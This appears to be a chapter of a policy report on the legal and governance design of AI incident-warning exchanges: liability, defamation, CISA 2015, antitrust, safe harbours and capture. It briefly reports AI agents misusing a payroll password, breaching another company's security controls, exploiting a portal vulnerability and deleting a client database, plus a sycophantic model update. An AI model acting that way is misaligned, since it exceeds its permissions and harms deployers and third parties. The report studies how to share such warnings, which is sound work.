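Graded release works only if firms report promptly, and a firm's lawyer may advise it to keep quiet. Firm A in the previous example told the exchange that its agent had misused the payroll password. If employees lost money as a result, that report could help them sue. Four legal risks affect the exchange of warnings:

- **Evidence:** somebody harmed by an incident uses the sender's report against it.
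- **Error:** a warning is wrong and damages the company it names.
- **Inaction:** a firm ignores a true warning, and its customers suffer.
- **Antitrust:** competitors who exchange warnings face a claim that they are colluding.

American law matters most here, because most of the leading developers are American.

### When a report becomes evidence

McGregor (2026), the author of *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms caused by AI. McGregor had hoped that companies would share their own incident records, but few have. McGregor blames tort law, which lets people sue for harm. A plaintiff must establish a harm to win damages, and an honest incident record describes both the harm and its cause. A court can order the company to hand over that record in *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side must produce relevant documents.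 The companies that best understand a failure therefore have the most reason not to write it down. The risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar suits were pending.

McGregor is arguing from incentives and doesn't measure how many records go unwritten. Liability doesn't prevent all disclosure, since OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. But OpenAI chose those cases itself, and it adopted its framework only after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode. McGregor also observes that many companies collect bug reports and user complaints, which contain some of the same information without the words "harm" or "incident".

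McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could make one company's product safer, but other firms would learn nothing from it.

Aviation deals with the problem differently. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the model for SAFE, since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them or suspend their licences. The system protects them in three ways:

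1. NASA removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report.
2. The FAA may not use a report to penalise the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.
3. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it waives the penalty, provided that the person reported it within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, it involved no accident, crime or lack of competence, and the FAA has not found the person in violation in the past five years.

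The FAA can still record the violation, and passengers can still sue.

SAFE's draft offers none of this. Regulators and affected parties would keep all their legal rights, and members would still have to publish a factual report. The difference is justified, because a pilot usually reports a mistake that hurt nobody, while most events that SAFE covers have already affected a third party, who may deserve compensation. A break-in by an agent might also count as a crime, so NASA's terms would exclude many of the incidents that SAFE is meant to cover. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, which gives them a reason to care about safety that a company may lack when its agent harms strangers.

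Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability. The two goals call for opposite designs, because people won't volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff. An AI exchange could likewise protect reports of near misses and leave harmful incidents to the state and EU reporting duties. But when a firm first reports, it often doesn't know whether the event was a near miss or a harmful incident.

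### When a wrong warning names a company

A company that sues for defamation in the United States must generally show that a statement of fact about it was false, that the sender was at least negligent, and that the statement did harm. Most states give some protection to statements made to people with a shared interest in the subject, but a sender can lose that protection by acting with malice or spreading the statement too widely. A notice to 20 deployers with similar set-ups is therefore much more likely to qualify than a press release. English law is harder on the sender, who must prove that the statement was true, although the company must show serious financial loss.

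e360's suit against Spamhaus ended in damages of three dollars without settling whether a listing is a protected opinion. *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* came closer to answering that question. Both companies sell security software. In 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs", and its product began to flag Enigma's programs as threats and quarantine them. Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes had changed the criteria to hurt a competitor. Malwarebytes relied on Section 230, the law that protects filtering decisions, which had already protected Kaspersky in a similar case in 2009.

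In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that Section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a rival's product for anticompetitive reasons. The lower court then dismissed the case again because it regarded the security company's labels for its rival's software as opinions. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that decision, again two to one. It held that calling a competitor's software "malicious" or a "threat" is a factual claim that a court can test, but that "potentially unwanted program" is too subjective to test. The dissenting judge feared that security companies would hesitate to flag suspicious software if a court might later disagree with them.

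Both rulings came before trial, when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so neither decided whether Malwarebytes had been wrong or had acted in bad faith. Enigma's main claim was for false advertising, which applies to commercial promotion, so a non-profit exchange would be a less obvious target than a developer that warned customers about a rival's model.

A sender's better option is to report what it observed, even though the vaguer label was safer in the 2023 ruling, because vague warnings are of little use to recipients. "Our agent deleted two databases in 400 runs, and the developer has not confirmed a fault" is safer than "this model is malicious", because it is true even if the cause turns out to lie elsewhere. It also gives recipients the failure rate and level of confidence they need.

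### When a firm ignores a warning or stays silent

A true warning can create a legal risk for the firm that receives it, because the firm can no longer claim that the danger was unforeseeable. After the 2013 theft of card data from Target, banks sued the retailer for negligence. In December 2014 a federal judge in Minnesota let the claim proceed, partly because the banks alleged that Target had switched off some security features and failed to heed warning signs.

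American courts sometimes judge negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. This is the same as the earlier rule for acting on a warning. The harm is *L* + *C*, because *L* was the harm prevented minus the cost of acting, so Hand's test is

*p*(*L* + *C*) > *C*, which rearranges to *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

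For the hospital with a 4.3 percent warning, the expected harm was $43,000, while a day without the agent cost $10,000. If the hospital kept using the agent and patients suffered because referrals disappeared, it could struggle to defend that decision in court. Suppose the games studio was storing a client's artwork. It could reasonably decline a $5,000 shutdown when the expected harm was $860, but not spending $100 to remove the agent's permission to delete would be harder to defend.

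Judges and juries seldom do this arithmetic, but a short note explaining why the firm chose its response would help it show that it took care. A recipient that fears any lawsuit might shut down after every warning, or stay out of an exchange to avoid receiving any. The exchange can discourage both by stating a probability and the least disruptive useful step, so that the recipient has a reasonable course to follow.

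A developer that knows of a fault and stays silent faces a different claim, for failure to warn. In many American states, a manufacturer must warn customers about serious dangers it discovers after a sale. This duty may apply to AI developers, but courts are still working out when software counts as a product. It would rarely extend to a competitor's customers, even if their agents had the same fault.

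### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers several of these risks, but only for certain kinds of information, mainly *cyber threat indicators* and *defensive measures*, such as a technique for blocking an attack. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private organisation for sharing or receiving either in accordance with the Act. The Act creates no duty to share, to warn others or to act on a warning. But it gives no immunity to a firm that ignores one, so a negligence claim under ordinary law remains possible.

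Under the U.S. Code, information that companies give to the federal government is exempt from public records laws and keeps any legal privilege or trade secret protection it had. Regulators generally may not use it against a company's lawful activities, though they may use it when developing some cyber security rules. The Act also exempts exchanges of indicators between competitors from antitrust law.

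These protections would leave the bookkeeping firm exposed in three ways:

- They cover the act of sharing, not the incident. Clients could still sue over the missing database and ask for the firm's logs.
- The Act leaves contracts in force, according to the U.S. Code. If the firm had promised its clients or its software supplier confidentiality, it could be in breach of contract.
- The firm would have to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, which takes time when the evidence is a transcript full of client records.

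The immunity also doesn't depend on whether the sender took care. The bill that the Senate passed in October 2015 would have allowed suits over gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but the final Act left that exception out. A company named in a false warning might argue that information about a threat that never existed is not an indicator. If courts accepted this, the Act would protect only senders whose warnings turned out to be right, which would defeat much of its purpose.

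The Act requires procedures for telling recipients when an indicator from a federal agency proves wrong, according to GovInfo, the government's publishing service. That requirement does not apply to warnings that private firms send one another.

### Whether a misbehaving agent is a cyber threat

Congress wrote the Act with human attackers in mind, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Its definitions in the U.S. Code are still fairly broad. Two of the listed kinds of indicator, reconnaissance and remote control of hijacked computers, must be "malicious", but others don't have to be, including a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, and the harm an incident caused.

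A *cybersecurity threat* is an action that could lead to an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system or its data, whether by weakening the system's security, exposing or corrupting the data, or making either unavailable. The definition does not mention an attacker. However, "effort" may imply a purpose, and "unauthorized" is hard to apply to an agent that had permission to do what it did but no instruction to do it. A plausible reading of the 2026 cases would be:

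| Event | Does a warning about it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Almost certainly | Agents defeated another company's security controls |
| Medicare breach | Very probably | The agent exploited a vulnerability in the portal |
| Uploads to public file-hosting sites | Probably | They threatened confidentiality, and users had not approved them |
| Deletion of the bookkeeper's database | Doubtful | The firm had given the agent permission to delete |
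| Sycophantic model update | No | It did not affect the security of a system |

The Act's protection is therefore least certain for warnings about the faults that ordinary deployers are most likely to see. The bookkeeping firm could argue that the agent damaged the integrity of its data without authority, but this would be a new question for a court, and the firm could not be sure of winning.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, is more optimistic. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he argued that the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", though he wanted Congress to update them. His main example was *distillation*, training a model on a rival's outputs. People carry out that attack, so his remark gives little reason to think the definitions cover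 agents that misbehave on their own. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), which Daniel co-wrote, found that the government's guidance on the Act, updated in November 2025, did not mention AI.

Two bills in Congress might help. The House renewal bill would make relatively minor amendments on AI, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025). A separate bill, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "failure", "hazard" and "safety incident" and start work on federal reporting. McGregor supports beginning with security incidents, where governments have experience and companies resist less. This is politically sensible, but the bookkeeping firm would have to wait for help.

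### Two lapses and a third deadline

The Act first expired on 30 September 2025. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Information that companies had shared before the expiry stayed protected, but new sharing was unprotected. A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 extended the Act to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

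Congress had not renewed the Act further by the end of November. The House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will accept a long renewal only if it also restricts the government's dealings with social media companies over speech. The federal budget has the same deadline as the Act. The most likely outcome was another stopgap lasting until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026), published on 30 November. Earlier stopgaps also extended the Act, so this one may too.

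If legal protection matters as much as its supporters believe, sharing should have fallen during the lapses. One congressional staff member had predicted a drop of "maybe an 80 to 90 percent", a figure that CNAS repeated. The available evidence doesn't show anything like that:

- Daniel said in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change", although uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share.
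- Sharing continued during the first lapse, but companies had to reassess the risks, according to Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025).
- GuidePoint Security's *CISO Survival Guide* (2025) mentions reports that some flows slowed or stopped, without giving numbers. GuidePoint sells security services.
- The government planned to keep its automated system, AIS, running through a lapse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025).

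Daniel's view carries some weight because he wants the Act renewed and had a reason to report a collapse. But he mainly sees companies that already share and have contracts with one another. The gaps were also short, and firms could expect Congress to fill them, so a permanent expiry might do much more damage.

The history of AIS supports the same conclusion, since it lost most of its participants between 2020 and 2023, while the Act was fully in force. Legal protection may be necessary for some firms, but it wasn't enough to keep most participants in the system.

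For AI, uncertainty about liability may matter more. According to Bureaucracy Times, the GAO reported on 20 November that experts were concerned that this uncertainty is a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. Long-term liability protection was one of the GAO's 16 policy options. The evidence is expert opinion rather than a count of withheld warnings, but it is consistent with McGregor's account.

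### When competitors talk to each other

Antitrust law is a particular worry for AI developers because a few competitors hold most of the evidence about incidents. In the United States, private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

In a joint statement in April 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce these laws, said that antitrust should not be an obstacle to properly designed sharing of cyber threat information. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans, so sharing it is unlikely to reduce competition. The same reasoning covers a warning that names a model version, a tool and a permission. But the statement describes how the agencies enforce the law, and it doesn't bind a private plaintiff. Courts must apply the exemption in the 2015 Act,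 however, as long as the Act is in force and the information qualifies.

The U.S. Code excludes price-fixing, boycotts, and exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans from that exemption. A developer that warns a rival about a fault should therefore not say which customers were affected or when the repaired model will go on sale.

The exclusion of boycotts creates a problem for automatic responses. If 200 deployers each read a warning and decide to pause an agent, their decisions are separate. But if they agree beforehand that all of them will pause whenever two report a fault, the developer could call the arrangement a boycott. The deployers would have a reasonable defence, since their purpose is safety, but an exchange can avoid the argument by sending evidence and letting each member set its own threshold for pausing.

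Even public statements carry some legal risk. In September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit is about limiting the supply of better models, which is much closer to antitrust law's traditional concerns than a warning about deleted files. It could still make lawyers more cautious about any contact between the four companies.

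For *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The respondents were not a random sample, but their answer makes sense for warnings about faults, which existing law probably allows. An exemption wide enough to cover "safety" in general could also hide agreements that have little to do with safety. Guidance, however, would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

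### How much protection to give

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours but leaves open how much they should protect. The main objection to safe harbours is that a sender who can't be sued has less reason to check a warning. Suppose a firm sees signs of a fault in another company's software. Sending a warning is worth $500 to the firm, because members that contribute receive more warnings in return. The warning has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrong one would cost the software company $100,000. The firm could reduce the chance of error to 10 percent by spending $50 on a search of its logs.

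| Rule | Net result of sending without checking | Net result of checking, then sending | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender pays for every wrong warning | −$29,500 | −$9,550 | Stays silent |
| Sender never pays | +$500 | +$450 | Sends without checking |
| Sender is protected only if it checked | −$29,500 | +$450 | Checks, then sends |

The check costs $50 and saves the software company $20,000 on average, but a firm with full protection from liability has no financial reason to do it. Making the firm pay for every error is even worse if the warning could have protected hundreds of others. Real negligence law is less harsh than the rule in the first row, since a firm that checked would usually win its case, though it might still spend more than $500 on lawyers.

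Members with full protection from liability still have reasons to be careful. An exchange can expel a member that keeps making mistakes, and recipients can ignore its warnings, as the Treasury team does with unreliable sources of indicators. These deterrents did not keep false indicators out of AIS. The Act's immunity may have contributed, but the system's design and missing context could explain the false indicators just as well.

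A *good-faith* rule protects a sender that honestly believed its warning. A *conditional* rule protects one that followed specified steps, as the FAA's does. The difference appears with two false warnings about the same accounting software:

- **An honest mistake.** The bookkeeping firm finds a command in its log that seems to show its agent deleting a database through the software. It reports the log entry, marks the cause as unconfirmed, and withdraws the warning within a day when it discovers that a colleague's script was responsible.
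- **A careless mistake.** A consultancy hears a rumour about the firm's loss. Without contacting the firm, it tells 5,000 clients that the software destroys data. It believes this, and takes a week to send a correction after learning the truth.

| Protection | Honest mistake | Careless mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Protected | Protected |
| Good faith | Protected, but the firm may have to prove what it believed | Probably protected, because the consultancy believed the rumour |
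| Conditional on stating the evidence and its origin, and correcting errors within two days | Protected | Not protected |

Only the conditional rule separates the two. A court can also apply it more quickly, because the warning itself shows whether the sender stated its evidence, while a dispute about honest belief may require months of testimony and internal emails. But a purely conditional rule could protect a dishonest competitor that filled in every field correctly. The rule should therefore not protect warnings the sender knew to be false, which would preserve claims like Enigma's if the plaintiff could prove them.

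Small firms can struggle to meet the conditions for protection. If the bookkeeper lost protection for leaving out a model version it didn't know, its lawyer would again advise it to stay silent. The law should accept "unknown" as an answer, excuse minor errors, and require nothing that takes more than an hour. A standard form would also help senders without a lawyer, if completing it honestly satisfied the conditions.

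These rules deal with wrong warnings, but not with the use of true ones as evidence. A 2005 American law on patient safety offers a workable model. It lets hospitals send analyses of their mistakes to specialised organisations, and those analyses are generally confidential and unavailable to people suing the hospital. The patient's original medical records stay available. An AI law could similarly protect the report to an exchange but leave the agent's logs open to discovery, so that the bookkeeper's clients would be no worse off than if the bookkeeper had stayed silent. The law would also need to require firms to keep the logs, because otherwise a firm could send a protected report and delete the evidence.

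Under the conditional rule, nobody compensates the accounting software company for the business it loses because of the honest mistake, which is a real drawback of encouraging early warnings. A fast correction to the same recipients would limit the loss, and an exchange could insure against the worst cases up to a fixed amount. Without a cap on the payout, one mistaken warning about a widely used model could bankrupt the insurer or the exchange.

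## Who controls an exchange and how it can be captured

One warning about a widely used model can lose its developer a lot of business, so both the developer and its rivals have reason to want a say in what an exchange publishes. An exchange is *captured* when some of the organisations it affects gain control of it and bend its decisions to their own interests.

An honest exchange will still delay some true warnings and issue some false ones, but if its mistakes keep favouring the same companies, it may have been captured. A developer that has evidence against a warning should send it to the exchange, and this is not capture as long as the staff are free to disagree and other firms can argue their case in the same way. A useful test is whether the exchange would have made the same decision about another company on the same evidence. A single case can't show this, so outsiders need records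 of many decisions to detect capture.

### Suppressing warnings about one's own product

A large developer can withhold evidence, dispute a report until it is out of date, or threaten to leave an exchange that depends on its records and fees. Suppose a warning would cost the developer $3 million in lost sales. Without the warning, customers would lose $10 million, and the developer expects to refund $1 million of that. Holding back the warning would therefore save the developer $2 million and leave its customers with $9 million in losses.

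Carmakers have behaved this way towards a regulator. Wei and Heim describe how the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left it unclear which documents about safety defects manufacturers had to hand over. During the agency's investigations, manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave misleading and confusing answers, and argued that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its vehicles for exactly the problems the agency had identified. These companies resisted from outside the agency, but a company with a seat on an exchange's board could do the same less visibly.

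A developer that helps to write an exchange's rules could also define "incident" to leave out the faults its own model is most prone to, which would keep them out of the exchange without anyone suppressing a report. Some American states left a similar gap in their rules on reporting data breaches by exempting encrypted data, and companies then stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. According to a study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this gap.

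### Overstating warnings about rivals

No court has decided whether Malwarebytes relabelled Enigma's software to hurt a competitor, and there seems to be no proven case of a member using an exchange against a rival. But a member has an obvious incentive to do so, and could do it without saying anything false.

Suppose a developer tests its own model and a rival's, and finds 20 real faults in each. It reports all 20 faults in the rival's model but only five in its own. Every warning is accurate, but the rival's model appears to be four times as faulty. Checking each warning would not reveal the problem, so the exchange would have to ask members how many tests they ran and how many faults they found on each model, including their own.

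### What the operator sells

An operator can also profit from its own decisions, as UCEPROTECT does when it charges for early removal from its blocklist. If an operator sends warnings a day earlier to members that pay more, small firms that can't afford the faster service stay exposed for longer, and the operator has a reason to keep the ordinary service slow.

In an AI exchange, conflicts of interest are most likely to arise over recommended remedies. SAFE would recommend security controls, and two of the companies that led the drafting, Cisco and CrowdStrike, sell security products. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the recommendations would be based on evidence from incidents rather than vendors' guidance. That principle is sensible, but someone still has to decide which failures deserve a recommendation. An exchange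 can reduce the conflict by describing what a control must do, such as blocking unapproved deletion of records, and letting members choose the product.

### Flooding the exchange with false reports

Outsiders can disable an exchange without joining it, by flooding it with fake reports. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal the "net neutrality" rules for internet providers, and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, and one student had sent more than 7 million. The commission could count or ignore these comments, but an exchange has to investigate reports before relying on them.

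Suppose an exchange's staff can check 60 reports a day and normally receive 40, four of which describe real faults. Then somebody sends 2,000 invented reports in one night, which a language model can now write cheaply and convincingly. The staff need 34 days to check them all. If they read the reports in random order, a real one waits 17 days on average. Honest reports can cause a similar backlog. Wei and Heim warn that ordinary product complaints could overwhelm a system meant for safety problems.

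The exchange can confirm that each sender is a real organisation, limit how many reports each can file in a day, and hide the sender's name from everyone else. This would be better than checking reports from established members first, which would make small deployers with no record wait longest. The exchange can't confirm who fully anonymous senders are or limit how many reports each files, and it would struggle to ask them follow-up questions. But fear of retaliation is a main reason individuals don't report, so an exchange may still want a small anonymous channel with its own staff.

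Evidence from the developer would help expose invented incidents, but a developer asked whether an incident happened could deny a real one. Developers of hosted models could instead digitally sign the record of each run, so that the exchange could confirm a record was genuine without asking the developer. This would not work for a model that a deployer runs on its own computers.

### The Frontier Model Forum and a planned standards authority

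The developers that run the Frontier Model Forum also make many of the models that warnings would concern. The Forum describes its mandate as setting up a "trusted and secure" way for industry, civil society and government to share information. It is reasonable to begin with a small group, because a collection of working jailbreaks could do harm if it leaked, and developers are the ones who can repair their models.

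The Forum's description of its agreement contains no rule on who may read a raw report or who may stop one from being passed on. A member can withhold a warning about its own model, and deployers cannot correct this because they are not part of the agreement.

Three of the Forum's founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, want a second body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside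 auditors, but its enforcement powers are unsettled (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies would therefore write the incident-reporting rules that they themselves have to follow.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's report, adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The best argument for the authority is that it could set common rules soon, while federal rules may be years away.

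The plan is modelled on FINRA, which supervises American brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The AI authority would also be funded by the industry, without that oversight.

It may also favour its founders less directly, because it would help define which models count as "frontier" and need assessment. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, would probably fall outside the first round. The standards could still apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that these developers will have little say in rules that then keep them out of the market.

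### Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and SAFE

The alliance behind SAFE has different interests. Nvidia launched it on 27 July with about two dozen founding members. The alliance published the SAFE draft eight days later and moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) had found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed such a group, and expected the move to make other companies more willing to contribute. According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), the Foundation argues that it offers a neutral setting where competitors can work together.

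Even when an exchange has a neutral host, its members can have a stake in the warnings it shares. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that when Nvidia launched the alliance, it called for regulators to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". A serious warning about an open-weight model would weaken that argument, and one about a closed model might strengthen it. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Forum, so the alliance's members are not all on one side. But an exchange with this history should expect people to compare how it treats open and closed models.

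Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the alliance when the draft appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined on 2 September, according to The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation*, and there has been no sign since then that any of the three has. Anthropic's Dario Amodei explained that he was worried about people using open-weight models as weapons, and called for mandatory safety tests of all models.

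The draft contains some protection against capture. The Linux Foundation describes independent governance with representatives from across the AI industry and its users. No single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings, so an organisation whose agent misbehaved could not veto SAFE's conclusions. The same process would apply to open and proprietary systems. Axios reported in August that governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers".

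If no government controls SAFE, it is harder for one to suppress a warning about a system its own agencies use. But then nobody in SAFE can force a reluctant company to hand over its logs. How well the rule about vendors works will depend on who appoints the governors. Even if no company dominates the board, most of its members could come from firms that sell AI or security products, with one seat for the thousands of businesses that only use them.

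### Industry, government and independent operators

In the nine safety-critical fields covered by Wei and Heim's review, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, regulators usually run the mandatory reporting systems because they can punish companies that don't report. But regulators can have conflicts of interest too. A regulator may avoid asking for reports if it thinks they will make its own work look bad.

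Government agencies that don't regulate the industry tend to win more trust. NASA's aviation system has received more than two million reports, which Wei and Heim attribute partly to NASA having no power over airlines. NASA also runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. That count may understate coverage if the largest companies joined, but a trusted operator is evidently not enough to secure wide participation. The aviation system also protected reporters from some penalties and involved the industry early in its design.

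Wei and Heim caution that if AI companies and their regulator were as close as airlines and the aviation regulator, this could raise concerns about capture. Aviation's strong trade unions help to run some of its reporting programmes and give staff a voice separate from their employers, but AI companies have almost no unions.

Independent databases avoid control by either industry or government, but often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than the companies that hold the logs. Independent databases can still draw on material from government and industry. A database of American dam incidents, for example, combines material from federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections.

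| Operator | Who sees raw reports | Who can stop a warning | Small deployers, open-weight developers and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member firms, if another member shares a report | The developer that holds the evidence | Only member firms take part |
| SAFE (draft) | The exchange, in confidence | No single vendor; final decision-maker unclear | Deployers and open-weight developers may join; the public sees later reports |
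| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | Undecided | No announced role for deployers or the public; some fear that open-weight developers will have little say |
| Regulator, as in California | Officials | Officials | The public may report incidents |
| Non-regulatory agency, as in aviation | NASA, which then removes names | NASA | An AI version could admit all three |
| AI Incident Database | Its editors | Its editors | Anyone may submit a report |

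Small users may not report to an exchange even if they have the right to. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers who had reported a product problem had gone to the retailer or service provider, 26 percent to the manufacturer and 10 percent to a government agency. The bookkeeping firm would probably call its software supplier first. An exchange should therefore collect reports from such suppliers, although they also have reasons to play down a fault.

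An independent operator backed by a regulator looks like the best arrangement for an AI warning exchange. The operator would read reports and issue warnings, and the regulator could require developers to supply evidence but could not block a warning. The operator needs access to evidence as much as it needs independence. The investigations into the Hugging Face intrusion were voluntary and narrow, and GovAI concludes that they left important questions unanswered. An operator with no power to obtain logs would have the same difficulty.

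### Counts, audits, recusal and appeals

An exchange should publish how many warnings it issued, refused and withdrew, how long each decision took, and which developer's model each warning concerned. Suppose it refuses 12 of 20 reports (60 percent) about models from companies on its board, and 24 of 80 reports (30 percent) about other companies' models. If every report had a 30 percent chance of refusal, the probability of refusing at least 12 of the 20 about board members' models would be about 0.5 percent.

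This would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of capture. Famous models may attract more careless reports, for example. Publishing the figures also gives staff a reason to make them look balanced, perhaps by refusing sound reports about small companies.

An outside auditor can settle such doubts by reading the reports behind the numbers. If six of the 36 refusals were improper, an auditor who read 12 chosen at random would have about a 93 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. The auditor must choose the sample, and somebody other than the exchange's largest members should choose the auditor. The planned Standards Authority would have trouble ensuring that independence, since it would certify the auditors who examine its own founders. An audit of refusals can't detect reports that a developer never sent.

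*Recusal* means that people with an interest in a decision take no part in it. Applied strictly to AI developers, this rule would soon leave nobody to decide. For example, a warning about Claude would exclude all three founders of the Standards Authority, because Anthropic makes the model, Google has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI competes with it. Recusal can therefore work only if most of the people who decide on warnings come from outside the leading developers and their investors.

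A company named in a warning and a firm whose report the exchange refused should both be able to appeal to people who did not make the original decision. If only named companies could appeal, a developer with many lawyers could contest every warning while a small deployer could not contest a refusal. The warning should stay in force during the appeal, with a label showing that the developer disputes it. Otherwise, a company could delay any warning by filing an appeal. Keeping the warning in force harms a developer that turns out to be right, so the exchange should decide the appeal within a day or two and send the result to everyone who received the warning.

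### More than one exchange

If one exchange refuses a sound report, the sender can take it to another. Suppose each of two exchanges has a 20 percent chance of suppressing a true warning about a powerful member. If they decide independently, the chance that both suppress it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. But the second exchange may add little protection if the same developers pay for both.

A second exchange also gives false reports another chance. If each exchange mistakenly issues 10 percent of the false reports it receives, the chance that at least one of them issues a given false report is

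1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

When two senders from the same firm issue the same report, recipients may count it twice. Exchanges that remove senders' names make this mistake more likely, because recipients can't see that the senders are connected.

Aviation shows that several reporting channels can work together. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the US regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic control staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added information to another 7 percent that other sources had also submitted. The regulator matched the duplicates, which gave it more detail about those collisions without counting them twice.

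Rival AI exchanges could recognise when they had received the same observation if each sender gave both of them the same code for it. A dishonest sender might use two codes to make one observation look like two. The exchanges could catch the simplest cases by comparing fingerprints of the log files, but the sender could defeat that check by changing a single character. For any warning serious enough to justify a shutdown, staff at the two exchanges would have to compare the times and commands recorded in the logs. They should do so after each exchange has decided what to do with the report, so that neither can persuade the other to suppress it.
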